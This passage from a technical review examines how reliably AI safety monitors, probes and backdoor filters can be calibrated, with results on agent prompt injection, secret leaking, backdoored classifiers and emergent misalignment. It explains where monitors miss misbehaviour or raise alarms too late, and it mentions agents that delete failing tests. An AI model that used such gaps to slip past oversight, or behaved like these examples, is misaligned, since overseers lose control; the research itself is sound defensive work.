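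### A simple threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues gave four monitors the same suspicion scores and calibration data. Two place a single threshold on the raw score, one with the averaged guarantee on false alarms and the other with the stricter guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. The other two are versions of E-valuator. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when its estimated density ratio reaches 1/α, and the calibrated version takes its threshold from held-out successful runs. The alarm unit is one complete output or conversation.

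| Data | Source of the score | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics, solved step by step | A model that grades each step | Within target, except for the anytime E-valuator at 5% and 10% | Calibrated E-valuator and stricter simple threshold about equal |
| FineHarm: single replies, some of them harmful | A model trained on FineHarm to spot harmful text | Within target for all four | Close to 100%; simple thresholds highest |
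| Anthropic red teaming: long conversations with people trying to elicit harm | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Within target for all four | Below 80%; calibrated E-valuator highest |

On MATH, a false alarm is a flag on a correct solution. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. The anytime E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit only on Mistral-7B's solutions. It also had the highest power on those solutions when the limit was low, but a monitor that exceeds its limit will usually catch more errors. In theory, the monitor can exceed its limit whenever the density ratio is only an estimate.

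The simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier on all three datasets. On MATH they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, and both E-valuators flagged them much later. This comparison probably overstates the simple thresholds' advantage, because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases near the end has a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

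Sadhuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that across six datasets and three agents, E-valuator had more power than a raw-score threshold with the same kind of high-confidence calibration, and that it stopped failing runs earlier. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The results probably disagree because the sequence of scores contains useful information beyond its most suspicious step on some tasks and not on others. The calibration method doesn't explain the disagreement, since Schirmer and colleagues used a looser bound that put their simple threshold at a slight disadvantage. A deployer can reasonably start with the simple threshold, which needs no labelled failures, and switch only if E-valuator does better on their own data.

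The choice of score made a much larger difference. Schirmer and colleagues also scored Mistral's solutions without the step-grading model, using the probability Mistral gave to its least likely token in each step. At a false alarm target of around 30%, monitors that used the grading model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's probabilities caught about half.

### The four-benchmark audit

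Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence before testing monitors on four benchmarks. Two use single inputs: monitors detect whether a user's message involves high stakes in Models Under Pressure (MUP), and predict whether a language model is about to refuse a request in LASR. The other two use agents. Monitors predict whether an agent will carry out a hostile instruction hidden in a tool result in AgentDojo, and whether an agent that operates business software will fail its task in ST-WebAgentBench.

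Gao tested a monitor that uses only visible information such as text, one that reads activations, and one that combines both. These are the results for the combined monitor:

| Benchmark | Alarm unit | Benign calibration units | False alarms and power, 5% limit | False alarms and power, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | One message | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | One request | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
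| AgentDojo | One case, ten attempts | 100 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | One type of task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should have at least 80% power at both limits, and none did. A deployer who can respond to alarms with little effort might accept lower power.

Adding activations still helped on MUP and LASR, raising power at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% on MUP and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Part of the LASR test overlaps with its official training data, but the results barely change on the 762 requests without this overlap, where the combined monitor had 71% power and 2.1% false alarms at the same limit.

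AgentDojo's results are harder to interpret because each case contains ten attempts by the same agent, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. A false alarm means that at least one harmless attempt passed the threshold, and a hit means that at least one harmful attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both harmless and harmful attempts, so they count toward both the false alarm rate and the hit rate. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 averaged activations over the whole request. Of the 38 cases with harmful attempts, it caught none at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. Other monitors had the false alarm rates above the 10% limit. The rate was 18.7% for the monitor that reads activations at the last token, and 20.0% for both the combined monitor and the one without activations. Since the monitor without activations also exceeded the limit, the problem at 10% was not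 specific to activations.

Gao warns against overinterpreting these failures. AgentDojo had too few positive cases, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 benign test units instead of the required 29. The two agent tests used one model, one layer of activations and, on AgentDojo, one kind of attack. The failures are good reasons to reject these particular alarms, but they cannot establish that activation monitors fail in general.

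The audit distinguishes three causes of failure: too few calibration units to justify a threshold, scores that overlap in the tail, and thresholds that do not transfer to new cases. Collecting more calibration data of the same kind reliably fixes only the first.

### Too little calibration data

ST-WebAgentBench is the clearest example, since it has 23 benign units and even a 10% limit requires 29. Recording more steps within each run would not have helped, because all the steps from one type of task count as a single unit. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps.

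The averaged guarantee would have allowed an alarm at a 5% limit, with the threshold at the highest of the 23 benign scores. But if the units are independent, the true false alarm rate would exceed 5% in about 31% of such calibration sets and 10% in about 9%. That risk may be acceptable if an alarm only sends a run to a reviewer, but probably not if it cancels a customer's order.

A shortage of benign messages can also reduce power without stopping all alarms, and it explains much of the monitor's apparent weakness on MUP. With 69 benign messages, a 5% limit forces the threshold up to the highest benign score, which only one new benign message in 70 exceeds on average, so the monitor's false alarm rate was about 1%. The 10% limit allowed the third-highest score, and power rose from 64% to 74%. With several thousand benign messages, a 5% limit would allow a threshold at least that low, so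 power would probably be 74% or more.

LASR had 372 benign requests, so it had less to gain. Gao checked how the activation monitor would perform without the safety margin for an unlucky calibration set. At the 10% limit, its power rose from 78% to 81%, but its false alarm rate rose to 11.4%. At the 5% limit, its power rose from 72% to 75%, so even unlimited calibration data would probably leave this monitor below 80% power at that limit.

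### Scores that overlap in the tail

A monitor has a problem in the tail when the few highest-scoring benign items score as high as much of the misbehaviour. The threshold has to be above those items, so the monitor misses any misbehaviour that scores below it. More benign data gives a better estimate of the right threshold, but the monitor still catches little at that threshold.

On AgentDojo, no monitor caught more than 2 of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. Part of the problem is that ten attempts count as one unit, so each harmless case gets up to ten chances to produce a high score. When Gao recalibrated the monitor that does not use activations for a single attempt per case, it caught 36% of positive cases with no false alarms, compared with 5% when it was calibrated for ten attempts. The single-attempt test had only 14 positive cases, and Gao ran it after seeing the main results.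 But it suggests that a deployer whose agents do not retry tasks should not rely on the ten-attempt figures as evidence for or against a monitor.

One possible remedy is to train the score only for the range of false alarm rates that matters. Gao retrained the LASR monitor to rank items well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its power rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Retraining for a 5% limit instead cut power from 72% to 57%. Gao had already inspected the test results by then, so the improvement at 10% is best treated as a finding to test further.

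Tied scores cause a more extreme version of the tail problem. *PrefixGuard* tests monitors on more than 62,000 recorded agent runs from four benchmarks: WebArena, τ²-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench. The alarm unit is a whole run, successful runs count as benign, and the false alarm target is 10%. The main monitor is a small neural network that estimates the risk of failure after every step. Averaged over different warning horizons, its detection rate ranged from 56% of failing runs on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench.

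The 25 silent runs out of 48 came from an alternative monitor in the same paper, a finite automaton with at most 64 risk states. An automaton is easier to inspect than a neural network, but many of this one's scores are tied. None of its 12 versions for WebArena raised an alarm.

A second kind of automaton, built from the neural network's own representation of events, also raised no alarms on WebArena. The 10% limit allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to pass the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the version, reached the riskiest state and so tied for the highest score. The neural network avoided this problem because it gave almost every run a different maximum score. The automata still kept 90% to 97% of the neural network's ranking performance.

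A larger calibration set would rarely end the silence, although the paper attributes it partly to the set's small size. On average, 23% of successful runs reached the riskiest state, and that share would stay about the same with ten times as many runs. Finer scores did help on SkillsBench, where increasing the number of states from around a dozen to between 80 and 167 cut the number of silent versions from 13 to 1. A deployer could also flag a random portion of the runs tied at the riskiest state. If 23% of successful runs reach that state, flagging 43% of all runs that reach it keeps false alarms at 10%, and the monitor catches 43% of the failing runs that get there instead of none.

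### Thresholds that do not transfer

An experiment on leaking secrets shows that a threshold can transfer well for single calls but badly for whole episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press a second agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. A probe read the second agent's activations before each call to the model, when the model had not yet written anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

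The main test used 89 new episodes with Qwen3-32B. The agent leaked the secret in 38 and refused throughout in 51. The probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls, a power of 82%. It also flagged 5.5% of the calls in refusing episodes. This per-call false alarm rate was close to the target, even though the agent was under pressure in the test but not in the calibration episodes. However, the rate varied between scenarios, from 1.9% to 14.3%.

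At the same threshold, the probe flagged at least one call in 30 of the 51 refusing episodes (59%). These episodes have a median of 23 calls, so independent false alarms at 5% per call would have flagged about 69% of them. The actual rate was a little lower because false alarms clustered within episodes. A deployer who shut down the agent at every flag would stop most of the agents that were following their instructions.

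Raghav then looked for a threshold that would flag about 5% of refusing episodes. A threshold set on the episodes used to train the probe flagged 29% of refusing episodes in the test. A larger set of training episodes might narrow the gap, but the proper solution is to calibrate on episodes that were not used to train the probe.

To show what a stricter threshold could achieve, Raghav chose one using the test episodes. It flagged 2 of the 51 refusing episodes and caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the first leak, compared with 33 under the original threshold. Even if a threshold transferred perfectly, the probe would therefore miss most leaks at this limit, because a few refusing episodes also score high. The count of 10 may be slightly too high because the threshold was chosen on the same episodes used to test it.

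Adding a second detector did not improve detection. Raghav tried halting an agent only when both the probe and a text monitor flagged the same call. With at most 5% of refusing episodes halted, the best pairing caught 9 leaking episodes, one fewer than the probe alone.

Raghav found another transfer problem in new episodes where the operator allowed the agent to share the secret. Right after the agent read the file with the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of these permitted disclosures. It appears to detect an upcoming disclosure more than a broken rule. The calibration episodes contained no permitted disclosures, so the 5% limit could not account for them. A company whose agents regularly pass credentials to each other for good reasons would get many more false alarms than planned, no matter how many calibration calls of the original kind it collected.

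The AgentDojo results are evidence of a transfer failure, but the false alarm rate was well over the 10% limit only with ten attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated for one, three or five attempts, the rate was between 8.8% and 12.7%. These tests reuse the same small set of cases, so it is unclear whether the later attempts differed in some way or the ten-attempt result was partly bad luck.

An alarm rate slightly above target does not always mean that a threshold failed to transfer. In *PrefixGuard*, the main monitor exceeded its 10% target on τ²-Bench in all 18 tests, with average rates between 10.8% and 13.1% for different warning horizons. But all the tests share the same 718 successful calibration runs and 718 successful test runs. If the runs are independent, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points in a typical split, so one unlucky split could account for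 most of the excess. The monitor's guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. More calibration data would help here by making an unlucky set less likely.

When a threshold really does not transfer, more data from the old source only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. The deployer needs benign data that resembles current use, with the same users, tasks and number of retries.

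### Alarms that come too late

None of the rates so far shows whether an alarm arrives in time to prevent anything. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) separate timing from detection by marking the token where a failure begins. Their example is a language model that gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit, which is convenient to study because people can agree fairly well on where the repetition starts.

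They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models and trained linear probes to recognise an approaching loop. The alarm unit is a whole response. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses triggered an alarm, then left it unchanged. The table shows the results for probes that read the models' ordinary activations:

| Model | Looping test responses | False alarms | Loops flagged | Flagged loops with an alarm before the start | The same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
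|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 5.6% | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 5.4% | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 5.2% | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes look excellent at flagging loops, but only those for Apertus and Llama usually do so before the loop begins. The comparison with random alarms matters because an alarm can precede a loop by chance, especially if the loop starts late in the response. Mistral's probe beats random alarms by only 9 percentage points, so it is useful for cutting a loop short but not for preventing one.

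AUROC does not measure how early a monitor catches a loop. De Negri and colleagues tested a trivial rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit. The rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model and catches every loop, but only once the model has finished producing the response.

The thresholds transferred well. Across all the probes, including versions with extra trained weights, false alarm rates on the test were between 4.5% and 5.6%. On prompts from two sources excluded from training and calibration, the rates were below 1%. Early warning transferred less well to these new sources. The ordinary probes for Llama and Mistral still flagged almost every loop, but did so before the loop began in only 20% and 12% of cases, respectively. A deployer who tracked only false alarms and power would have missed this problem.

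Agent monitors can also catch a failure too late to give much warning. In *PrefixGuard*, a simple method that looks for unusual combinations of actions caught every failing run on three of the four benchmarks at the 10% setting, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised an alarm. The main monitor can warn earlier if it is trained to predict eventual failure instead of failure within the next three steps. On WebArena, this change increased the average warning from 4% of the run to 40% and power from 51% to 66%.

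Raghav's probe gives very little warning before a leak. In development tests, its AUROC was 0.96 for detecting the call that leaks the secret, but 0.75 for predicting the leak one call earlier. That is enough warning to block a message before it goes out, provided the deployer pauses the agent while something checks the flag.

### Limiting misses: the case of backdoors

All the thresholds above limit false alarms, but for some threats a miss is worse. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a rare word or a particular writing style. A deployer would like to limit the share of triggered inputs that the monitor misses, but cannot calibrate on examples of an attack nobody has discovered.

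*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing a set of clean inputs with the mixed batch that the deployer wants to filter. Suppose that 80% of the batch is clean, and that one range of scores contains 10% of the clean calibration inputs but 16% of the batch. Clean inputs account for only 8 of those 16 percentage points, so an input in this range has a 50% chance of being clean. The method accepts inputs from most to least likely to be clean, and stops when the estimated share of poisoned inputs among those accepted reaches the limit. It also estimates the clean share of the batch from the scores. Its threshold therefore depends on the test batch, unlike the others in these experiments.

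The limit applies to the share of accepted inputs that are poisoned. Hu and colleagues describe their "false acceptance rate" as the proportion of poisoned inputs that the filter mistakes for clean ones, which would be the miss rate, but their formula divides by the number of accepted inputs. This makes it the counterpart of the false discovery rate for acceptances. If 20% of inputs are poisoned and the filter accepts 99% of the clean ones, a false acceptance rate of 10% means that about 44% of the poisoned inputs get through. If fewer than 10% of inputs are poisoned, a filter that accepts everything meets the same limit.

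The method came close to its goal of keeping the false acceptance rate within a set limit. Hu and colleagues tested it on reviews, news articles and social media posts, with four kinds of attack and 20% of test inputs poisoned. Two of their target models were BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards. They tried two scores, giving 48 combinations for these two models. With a 10% limit, the average false acceptance rate was too high in 13 of the 48, but never went above 11.7%. Small excesses are unsurprising because the proof guarantees the limit only as the calibration set and the batch grow.

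The results also show that a filter can limit false alarms and still miss nearly all of an attack. For one attack on a BERT news classifier, a filter designed to limit false alarms accepted 95% of clean inputs and, by calculation from the reported rates, nearly all of the poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues' method used the same scores but accepted 90% of clean inputs and roughly a third of the poisoned ones, so rejecting about 5% more of the clean inputs stopped about two thirds of the attack. But for an attack that used writing style as its trigger, on a classifier of toxic posts, the method rejected 45% of clean inputs and still slightly exceeded its limit. In that case, the scores of clean and poisoned inputs overlap too much for any threshold to protect the model without rejecting many clean inputs.

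## Experiments on claims about a whole model

An alarm concerns a single transcript, but researchers also make claims about a whole model, for example that it tends to misbehave in certain situations, that one of its internal features tracks a behaviour, or that a particular text was in its training data. Anyone who tests hundreds of such claims and reports the striking ones will report many false ones, so several groups have tried e-BH, knockoffs and conformal p-values on these claims too. The methods' error limits held best when researchers compared each claim with real data in which the effect was absent, and often failed when they used an imitation of such data.

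### Behaviour patterns

A tester who gets one harmful reply from a model still doesn't know how often the model behaves that way. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, look for patterns and state each as a hypothesis that a test can reject. To claim that a model often writes long summaries of famous novels, they would have to reject the hypothesis that at most 20% of its summaries exceed 100 words.

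In the experiments, language models searched for patterns in other models. In the two text tasks, they looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and for situations in which a model leaves out hedging words. The three image tasks concerned the colours of cats, the handedness of people and the reflection of visual patterns.

At first the searching models used no statistics. Depending on the method, they asked the target model about its habits, sent it prompts from a fixed list of topics, chose prompts based on earlier replies, or kept a research log. These methods had false discovery rates of about 40% to 95%. On the text tasks, asking the target model about itself was the least reliable method, with 93% of claims false.

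Madras and colleagues then used half the query budget for the search and the other half to test its claims on fresh replies. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH. This brought false discovery rates close to the 10% target on average, but lost 36% of the true discoveries. On the handedness task, rates with e-BH still ranged from 3% to 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some claims were not precise enough to test properly.

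### How DISCO works

Part of the loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, which makes the threshold too strict if the search tests fewer. Using the actual number is unsafe, because a search with access to the evidence might stop adding hypotheses as soon as a false one happened to have a high e-value. The low count would then make the threshold more lenient, and the false hypothesis would be more likely to pass.

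DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the actual number but hides most of the evidence from the search.

1. A language model proposes a new hypothesis or chooses an earlier one for more testing. It sees the wording of earlier hypotheses, how many times DISCO has tested each, and a rough band for the strength of the evidence, but not the target model's replies.
2. A separate language model writes a batch of prompts for that hypothesis, and DISCO sends them to the target model.
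3. A statistical test on the replies gives a p-value. DISCO converts it to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by the result.
4. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when its total reaches 50, or after three batches. It also drops any hypothesis whose total falls below 0.99.
5. When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

One valid conversion from p-values to e-values is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. If three batches in a row each give a p-value of 0.01, multiplying their e-values gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. With a 10% limit and 10 hypotheses, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 100, so this hypothesis passes. It would have failed if the researcher had planned for 40 hypotheses, because the threshold would have been 400.

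The guarantee doesn't cover runs in which a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50. Madras and colleagues put the chance of this at about 3% on average, so the overall false discovery rate could in theory reach about 13%. They also ran a version that gives the search exact e-values below 50 but requires a larger correction, and they averaged the results where they ran both versions. Both versions assume that the target model stays the same throughout and does not remember earlier queries.

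### What DISCO found

The table gives average results per run. The first two rows show whichever search method found the most true patterns.

| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated FDR, text | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best search without error control | 4.0 | 3.7 | 27% | 51% |
| Best search with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2% | 10% |
| Simpler DISCO with a fixed maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
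| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |

DISCO found more true patterns than even the best search without error control, which more than offset the discoveries lost to e-BH. Part of this gain came from directing queries to promising hypotheses, which the simpler version with a fixed count also does. That version already did slightly better than the best uncontrolled search. Letting the count vary then added 62% more true discoveries on text and 68% more on images.

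DISCO found fewer true patterns than another method in two of the seven combinations of task and models, which the averages do not show. On the reflection task, DISCO found 1.1 true patterns per run, compared with 2.3 for the investigator method without e-BH. On the recipe task, one of the simpler methods found more than DISCO when an OpenAI model ran the search.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behavior patterns, so Madras and colleagues checked each claim by sending the target model 100 fresh queries. They counted a claim as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. A false claim has up to a 5% chance of passing this check, and a weak but real pattern may fail it. They estimated the false discovery rate mainly from the number of large new p-values, since false claims produce large p-values as often as small ones. Neither the check nor the estimate shows whether a pattern would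 persist if the prompts were written differently.

DISCO's estimated error rates are far below the 10% limit, so a stricter limit might lose few true discoveries. On the text tasks, lowering the limit to 2.5% reduced true discoveries from 7.1 to 6.6.

A much simpler rule, which accepts each hypothesis as soon as its own e-value reaches 10 regardless of the others, also did well. It averaged 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images, with an estimated false discovery rate of 1%. But this rule limits the chance of a false alarm on each hypothesis, not the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. In simulations where true patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the limit, as the base-rate arithmetic predicts.

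### Internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features, which makes them attractive signals for a monitor. But there are thousands of them, so some will seem to predict any given label by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to find features that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The experiment used 4,096 sentences and one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. That was too few sentences to estimate the correlations among all 32,768 of the autoencoder's features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

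This preselection ignored the labels, so it didn't favour features that happened to fit them. But it left out 98% of the features, including those that are rarely active, so it would probably have excluded a feature that responds only to rare misbehaviour.

Enkhbayar treated the 512 features as jointly normal and drew one knockoff for each. This method lets every knockoff differ from its original by the same amount, so a few nearly redundant features can force all the knockoffs to be close copies. Enkhbayar then fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 real and knockoff features. Each real feature's score was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. At a 10% limit, the filter selected 129 features.

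The guarantee limits the average share of false positives to 10% over many repetitions of the experiment, each with new sentences and new fakes. The share could be 5% in nine repetitions and 55% in the tenth, and the average would still be 10%. Enkhbayar ran the experiment once, with one random seed, so the share among the 129 features selected could be well above 10%. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the statement Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". A different seed would produce different fakes and perhaps a different selection.

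Even the guarantee on the average is doubtful here, because the features are far from normally distributed. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences, so it is easy to tell apart from its normally distributed fake, which is almost never exactly zero. This breaks the assumption behind the filter.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features the filter did not select carry no relevant signal. The filter limits false selections but does not limit misses, so many of those features could be useful. The paper also cites as evidence that selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the rest, but this was bound to happen because the filter chose them for their high scores. A better check would be to predict the sentiment of new sentences from the selected features alone. Enkhbayar reports an accuracy of 77%, but only on the sentences used for training.

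### Texts in the training data

Copyright holders want to know whether a developer trained a model on their work, and benchmark designers want to know whether the training data included their questions. The null hypothesis is that a text was not in the training data, so a false discovery may mean falsely accusing a developer of training on it.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the knockoff filter to this problem in *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* and called the method KTD. A separate language model writes ten paraphrases of each text to serve as the fakes. The score is based on how much the target model's parameters would change with further training on a text. They should change less for a text the model has already learned than for paraphrases of it.

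Hu and colleagues tested KTD on three small models fine-tuned on part of each of three datasets. With a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the actual rate was 19% to 23% on Wikipedia texts, 10% to 24% on news summaries, and 7% to 10% on BBC articles. Only two of the nine model-dataset combinations were below 10%, though two others were only 0.1 percentage points above it.

The likely cause is the quality of the paraphrases. The filter assumes that when the model has seen neither a text nor its paraphrase, either is equally likely to get the higher score. If the paraphrases are slightly unnatural, the originals may tend to score higher, and the filter then underestimates the number of false discoveries.

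More paraphrases can't fix this, because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias. When Hu and colleagues used ten paraphrases instead of one, the false discovery rate fell in seven of the nine combinations but rose from 19% to 23% and from 19% to 24% in the other two. They controlled the rate much better by keeping only unseen texts whose scores were balanced around zero, but an auditor can't do this without already knowing which texts are unseen. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026), which uses machine rewrites as knockoffs to tell human writing from AI text, relies on the same symmetry and acknowledges that the symmetry may hold only approximately.

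**Real unseen texts** avoid the need for paraphrases. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents PTDI, a method that compares suspect texts with texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. It calculates conformal p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On Wikipedia texts, with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, PTDI's rate was 4.9% and KTD's was 13.1%. PTDI used KTD's paraphrase-based score in its comparisons with KTD, so its advantage came from the calibration rather than from a better score.

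PTDI also has more power than the standard procedure, which is stricter than its setting implies. If half of the suspect texts are unseen, the standard procedure set to 10% keeps the false discovery rate below 5%. PTDI estimates the unseen share from the number of p-values near 1, which texts from the training data rarely have, and loosens the threshold to match. Because this share is an estimate, the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of suspect texts grows.

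Even so, PTDI found very little of the original training data of three large language models. At a 10% limit on the Wikipedia benchmark, it identified between 0.5% and 6% of the training texts, depending on the model and score. KTD found more than 85% on the same benchmark, but in models that had just been fine-tuned on those texts for three to ten passes.

PTDI also needs reference texts that resemble the unseen suspect texts. The Wikipedia benchmark makes this easy because all its unseen texts describe events after 2023. A novelist who suspects a developer trained on their older books would have only newer books as a safe reference. An unseen older book may score as more familiar than a newer one because the model's training data included reviews and discussions of it, and PTDI would then produce too many accusations.

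**Surrogate models** are another source of reference data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers and assumes that the investigator has other images from the same source as the training set. The investigator trains surrogate models on some of these images to learn how a classifier's outputs differ between images it was trained on and other images. The surrogates' scores on the remaining images are used for calibration, so the error limit depends on how closely the surrogates behave like the real model.

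### Long documents and whole collections

A model may have memorised only a few passages of a long document. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, divide each document into chunks and compute a p-value for each chunk by comparing it with chunks from unseen documents. They then combine the p-values in an average that gives great weight to very small ones. A chunk with a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318 to the average, while one with a p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing.

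On scientific papers, this method had a slightly lower AUROC than averaging the evidence (0.755 against 0.760), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 15.6% of training papers instead of 7.4%. Niu and colleagues then calibrate the document scores on unseen documents and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The table compares their results with those of the other two text methods.

| Method | Reference | FDR at a 10% limit | Power at that limit |
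|---|---|---|---|
| KTD (Hu and colleagues) | Paraphrases | 7% to 24% | 35% to 100% after fine-tuning |
| PTDI (Liu and colleagues) | Unseen texts | Within the limit | 0.5% to 6% on original training data |
| Document audit (Niu and colleagues) | Unseen documents | Within the limit except with one skewed reference set | At most 13% on scientific papers, under 33% on synthetic text, over 90% at best on medical records |

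The exception occurred on medical records, when the reference set contained too many long answers and only 10% of the suspect records came from the training data. Niu and colleagues prove that a mismatch of size δ raises the limit on the false discovery rate by at most δ, so a mismatch of 0.05 would raise a 10% limit to at most 15%. But δ measures the difference between the joint distributions of all the scores, so small differences in each document can add up to a δ so large that the bound is no longer useful.

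Detecting that a collection contains training documents is much easier than identifying which documents those are. When half the scientific papers in a collection came from the training data, a test on the whole collection detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure identified fewer than 10% of the training papers. However, the collection test detects any difference in scores, including one caused by topic or date.

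### Combining lists

An error limit on each of several lists doesn't carry over to a combined list. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) shows this for the reverse task of choosing benchmark questions that none of several models has trained on. In a simulation with four models, the researchers made a list of apparently clean questions for each model, using a 10% error limit. Among questions on at least one list, 76% were in some model's training data. Among questions on all four lists, 37% still were.

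The second result can occur because keeping only the choices on all four lists discards part of each list. As with a filter that discards flags, the false share rises if a larger fraction of the correct choices is lost than of the errors. Choices that four lists agree on can therefore be less reliable than those on a single list, which may seem surprising.

Testing the combined claim directly solves this problem. Each question gets the largest of its four p-values, which is small only if the question looks clean for every model. Using the largest p-value makes the test more cautious, so Liu, Zeng and Wei's method corrects for this. It had an error rate of 3.8% in the same simulation. Companies that merge flags from several monitors should likewise check the share of false flags in the merged list, whether reviewers read transcripts flagged by any monitor or only those flagged by all.

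### What monitors can borrow

A deployer who suspects that an agent deletes failing tests when short of time could use DISCO's procedure to check this before building a monitor. If the pattern is confirmed, the deployer also knows where to look for the misbehaving transcripts needed to measure the monitor's power. Madras and colleagues mostly tested harmless habits, such as recipe length, so it is unclear how well DISCO would find rare or concealed misbehaviour.

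When a deployer uses knockoffs to choose a monitor's signals, choosing a useless one does less harm than a false accusation, because a single bad signal among many may only add a little noise to the monitor's score.

The document audit's formula for combining chunks could also help with long agent runs in which only a few steps are suspicious. Similarly, a test on a whole week of transcripts might detect a change too faint to show in any one of them, though reviewers would still have to find out whether the change was harmful.

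None of these methods sets the threshold for a live alarm. DISCO's limit, like the knockoff filter's, covers only what it selects, not a monitor's later flags on transcripts. Suppose DISCO correctly finds that a model misbehaves in 30% of its replies to a certain kind of request. An alarm on every reply to that kind of request would be wrong 70% of the time.

The training-data methods are closer to a live monitor because they flag individual items, and two of them use the same conformal p-values. But their reference texts show only how a model scores writing it was not trained on. To learn how a monitor scores benign behaviour, the deployer needs benign transcripts from the model now in use. KTD's errors are a reason not to produce these transcripts by having another model rewrite real ones.

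## Experiments during training

A developer would rather catch misbehaviour during training than after release, when it is harder to fix. But training undermines a calibrated threshold because the model keeps changing after calibration. Benign outputs at step 400 may score differently from the benign outputs used to set the threshold at step 0, and exchangeability then fails even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer also can't treat every change in scores as a fault, because training is meant to change the model. The blind-set theorem therefore applies to any monitor that relies only on its scores.

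The problem gets worse if flags affect what the model learns. When a flag lowers the reward, training makes unflagged outputs more common, and these include misbehaviour that the monitor misses. A monitor that only observes creates no such pressure by itself. (A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the fewest flags creates some of it by hand.)

### Watching a model during fine-tuning

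Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a narrow set of example replies. A model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers can test for this by questioning the model at every checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training), but generating and grading all the answers takes a lot of compute.

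Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a cheaper monitor that reads activations:

1. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they collected the original model's activations on 150 prompts that encouraged the trait and 150 that discouraged it. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for the trait.
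2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction.
3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turned the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

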